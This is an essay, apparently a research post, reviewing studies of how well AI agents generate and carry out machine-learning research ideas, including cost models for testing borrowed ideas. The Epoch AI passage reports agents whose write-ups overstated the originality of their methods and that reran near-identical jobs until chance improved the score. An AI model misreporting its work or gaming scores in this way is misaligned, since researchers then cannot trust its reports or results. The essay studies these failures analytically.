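Si and colleagues followed up their 2024 comparison of human and AI ideas by recruiting 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. The agent from that comparison had written 24 of the assigned ideas, and human experts had written the other 19.

The researchers chose their topics but were assigned ideas, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Each spent about 100 hours on the work, then submitted code and a short paper. Four or five new reviewers scored each project without knowing where the idea had come from.

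| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost their entire advantage, and their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended up ahead, but with only 43 ideas, that lead could be due to chance. Treating all 181 reviews as independent makes the lead significant on some measures, but the reviews aren't independent, because several concern the same project.

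Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI-generated idea for reducing bias would make a solid paper, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers who could see the results also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and heavy computing requirements.

The fall in novelty is more surprising, since a method is equally new whether or not it works. Perhaps novelty falls because a proposal can be vague about what is new, while a finished paper has to show exactly what the method does.

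Reviewers liked one AI idea that borrowed from sociolinguistics, partly because native speakers and cultural experts would judge the model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved. Researchers replaced the planned human evaluation in this way for six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas. Excluding those six ideas barely changed the overall result.

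### What this means for studies that stop at novelty

Early ratings were also a poor guide to which ideas would do well. The correlation between ideas' overall scores before and after they were carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for that group could be anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.32. Disagreement between reviewers lowers these correlations, so the ratings may predict results somewhat better than the figures suggest. But in the earlier example of outsiders with weaker but more varied ideas, even with 200 tries, the outsiders did better only when the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality was at least about 0.73.

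This weakens the case for outside material that rests on novelty ratings, including PaperGym's, which came from a language model. It doesn't refute that case, because those studies compare AI ideas with other AI ideas, and execution might lower both sets of scores equally. I expect ideas based on outside material to lose more, because PaperGym's judge already rated them less coherent and an incoherent method is hard to build, but nobody has tested this. Si and colleagues also tested only prompting techniques from a 2024 model, and newer models may write more realistic proposals.

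Cost helps explain why so few studies carry out the ideas they evaluate. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,600 per idea before computing costs.

### Letting results guide the next ideas

Automation makes ideas much easier to test. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a program that turns a written idea into code, runs the code and returns a score. They gave Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 two problems: improving a small model's training on mathematics questions, and training a small language model from scratch more quickly.

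Each model proposed 50 or 80 ideas per round for ten rounds. After the first round, half of the ideas were variations on earlier successes, and the other half had to be completely new. The share of variations then grew.

The best method for the mathematics problem raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result from students in a Stanford course with the same assignment (68.8%). The best method for the second problem cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although human experts had reached 2.1 minutes. In a test on the second problem, GPT-5 did much better with feedback than when it proposed the same number of ideas without seeing any results.

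Si and colleagues didn't measure how varied the ideas were during this search, but the models behaved differently. Sonnet found early that a simpler training objective worked better for mathematics, and built on it in every later round. It reached the top score in round two and then stopped improving. About 41% of its ideas for that problem only changed settings such as the learning rate. Opus mostly proposed new algorithms and kept improving for longer, but its best mathematics score was only 61.6%.

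The results on the training-speed problem resemble the trade-off that makes variety attractive. The table shows the loss, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, after a fixed training time. The starting method had a loss of 3.255.

| | Changed settings, average | Changed settings, best | New algorithm, average | New algorithm, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
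| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

New algorithms did worse on average than changes of settings for all three models, but the best of them matched or beat the best change of settings. This strong top result is partly due to the number of tries, since GPT-5 tested more than five times as many new algorithms as changes of settings. The categories also overlap, as Opus's winning method combined several changes to the model's design with a long list of new settings.

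One of Sonnet's ideas for the mathematics problem, drawn from psychology, was to have the model store facts and intermediate results as it worked, imitating human working memory. This scored 58.0%, well above the starting method but well below the simpler objective. The score alone doesn't show whether the memory caused the gain.

Using the same scores to train the model that proposes the ideas, through reinforcement learning, narrowed its range much more. This training raised the average result but not the best one. On the training-speed problem, two simple changes accounted for 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end. Si and colleagues found that ideas with longer reasoning behind them more often failed to run, and a failed run scored zero. The model therefore learned to propose ideas that were easy to implement. A method from outside machine learning may need unfamiliar code, so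 this kind of training could discourage it even if the idea is good.

Si and colleagues also tried penalising ideas that shared words with those from the previous round. The ideas didn't become more alike, but their scores didn't clearly improve, and the researchers stopped the run early. Wording may have been the wrong target, since the more successful correction in *REI* worked on families of methods.

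Kargupta and colleagues argue that testing ideas too early pushes models towards small refinements within one field, and they designed Idea-Catalyst to delay testing. The reinforcement learning result supports their concern. But delaying tests means relying longer on ratings, which are unreliable. A compromise would be to allow several attempts to fix each unfamiliar idea before counting its score against it.

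### How current agents handle open questions

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI agents can invent a useful training method without help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They tried to match a recent method developed by humans, which neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

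Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their write-ups also made their methods sound more original than they were, so a judge who read only the write-ups would have overrated the methods.

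The follow-up tests are more relevant to outside material because the models had access to the right idea. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human method in training, partly rebuilt it and got the highest score of any model, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to build the method and gave up after several poor results. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. If agents struggle to reproduce a machine-learning method that is known to work, they will probably find it even harder to adapt one from immunology that nobody has tried on their problem.

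Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose research questions with no single score for success. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when data in tables has changed. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed Claude's two papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

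A lack of ideas doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since the reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses were similar to those they had come up with themselves. But the agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the results were poor. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

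In their essay about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say that the study's authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into an early view. The answer affects how much outside material could help. It might give an agent that is short of ideas something new to try, but an agent that abandons good hypotheses after one weak test would probably abandon borrowed ones too. I favour the second explanation because of the reviewers' comments on the first hypotheses.

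Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred answers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, but both companies have since released stronger models.

Some agents occasionally do very well. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) removed the main method from each of five award-winning or highlighted papers and had a GPT-5 agent look for a replacement. The agent beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the paper's own method. A team can make good use of such an unreliable agent if an automatic score identifies the successful run.

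### Alignment problems without a score

No program can decide whether a set of tests is enough to show that a model is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that errors on fuzzy problems like this one can go unnoticed because human judgement is the only check.

In the April trial on weak-to-strong supervision, a method that didn't work got a low score, however well the agent argued for it. If a person judges the methods instead, a mistake that the person can't see counts as a success, and other researchers may build on it.

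Suppose that 10 of 100 proposals are sound, and a reviewer accepts 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the rest. The reviewer accepts 8 sound proposals and 18 unsound ones, so 31% of the accepted proposals are sound. If the proposals come from a field the reviewer doesn't know, the acceptance rates might be 65% and 35%, and the sound share would fall to 17%. Later tests would remove most of the unsound proposals if the problem is outcome-gradable, but those proposals would stay if the problem is fuzzy.

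These rates are invented, but there are good reasons to expect researchers to judge unfamiliar work less well. An alignment researcher may not know what a borrowed method assumes, may mistake a textbook technique for an original insight, or may reject a sound idea because its vocabulary is strange. Reviewers often disagree even within their own field. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

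A language model could list the assumptions behind a borrowed method, but deciding which ones matter is harder. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviews contained many of the experts' main criticisms but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. Chen, Zhao and Cohan cite evidence that AI reviews of papers concentrate on technical validity and cover novelty less than expert reviews do.

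One reply is that an expert from the source field can check the idea. In the earlier example of estimating two weak models' error rates, an epidemiologist would know to ask whether the models make their mistakes independently. An alignment researcher might not know to ask that question but would know how to answer it.

A small experiment may be enough to find out. If two models each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of questions. If they agree 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, both will be wrong on 15%. On 200 questions with known answers, the researcher would expect about 8 shared mistakes in the first case and 30 in the second, a difference that is easy to detect. The researcher could reject the borrowed method, or change it to allow for shared mistakes, before training anything.

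This reply works when an idea depends on a testable assumption, but it works less well for the questions where alignment researchers most need help. For example, two models might make independent mistakes on easy questions with known answers but share their mistakes on hard questions that people can't answer. An epidemiologist could point out this danger but couldn't measure it. An expert in the source field may also know too little about AI to notice where the comparison fails, so they would need to work with an AI expert, which takes more of both experts' time.

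### The price of a test

Whether outside material is worth using depends partly on the resources each test takes. Suppose half of a team's usual ideas are workable enough to test, compared with a quarter of its ideas based on outside material. Suppose also that the quality of workable ideas is normally distributed with the same mean in both groups, but with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for the usual ideas and $2\sigma$ for those based on outside material.

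Suppose also that the ideas are independent, that nobody can spot an unworkable one before paying for a full test, and that the tests rank the workable ones correctly. With a budget $B$ and a price $c$ per test, the team can afford $B/c$ tests. The expected quality of its best idea, measured from the average workable idea, is then approximately

$$\sigma\, e_{B/2c} \ \text{ for usual ideas,} \qquad 2\sigma\, e_{B/4c} \ \text{ with outside material}$$

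where $e_n$ is the expected best of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the results for a budget of $10,000, in units of $\sigma$.

| Price of a test | Number of tests | Usual ideas | With outside material |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| $1,250 | 8 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| $250 | 40 | 1.87 | 3.08 |
| $25 | 400 | 2.75 | 5.02 |

At $2,500 per test, close to what Si and colleagues paid per idea, the team's usual ideas are the better choice. With only four tests, there is also a 32% chance that none of the outside ideas is workable, compared with 6% for the usual ones. At $25 per test, slightly more than the cost of an hour of an agent's work in the April trial, outside material is far better.

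Doubling the spread is a generous assumption, since no study has measured how much outside material changes the spread of tested results. If outside material raised the standard deviation by only a quarter, the two approaches would be nearly equal at 40 tests (1.92 compared with 1.87). If it doubled the spread but also lowered the average workable idea by $\sigma$, the lead at 40 tests would shrink to about 0.2. In both cases, the team would do better with its usual ideas if it could run only eight tests.

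With a small preliminary experiment, the team no longer has to run a full test of every unworkable idea. Without one, finding each workable idea takes two full tests with the usual ideas and four with outside material. If a check that took a tenth of the work of a full test caught every unworkable idea, these figures would fall to the equivalent of 1.2 and 1.4 full tests, and outside material would require only about 17% more work.

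The check also has to let good ideas through. If it wrongly rejected half of the workable outside ideas, the team would need 1.8 tests for each one that survived, and it might never learn that it had rejected its best idea. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they dropped ambitious hypotheses after small, weak experiments. A preliminary experiment should therefore test an assumption the idea depends on, as the count of shared mistakes does, instead of running a small version of the whole method and judging it by its first score.
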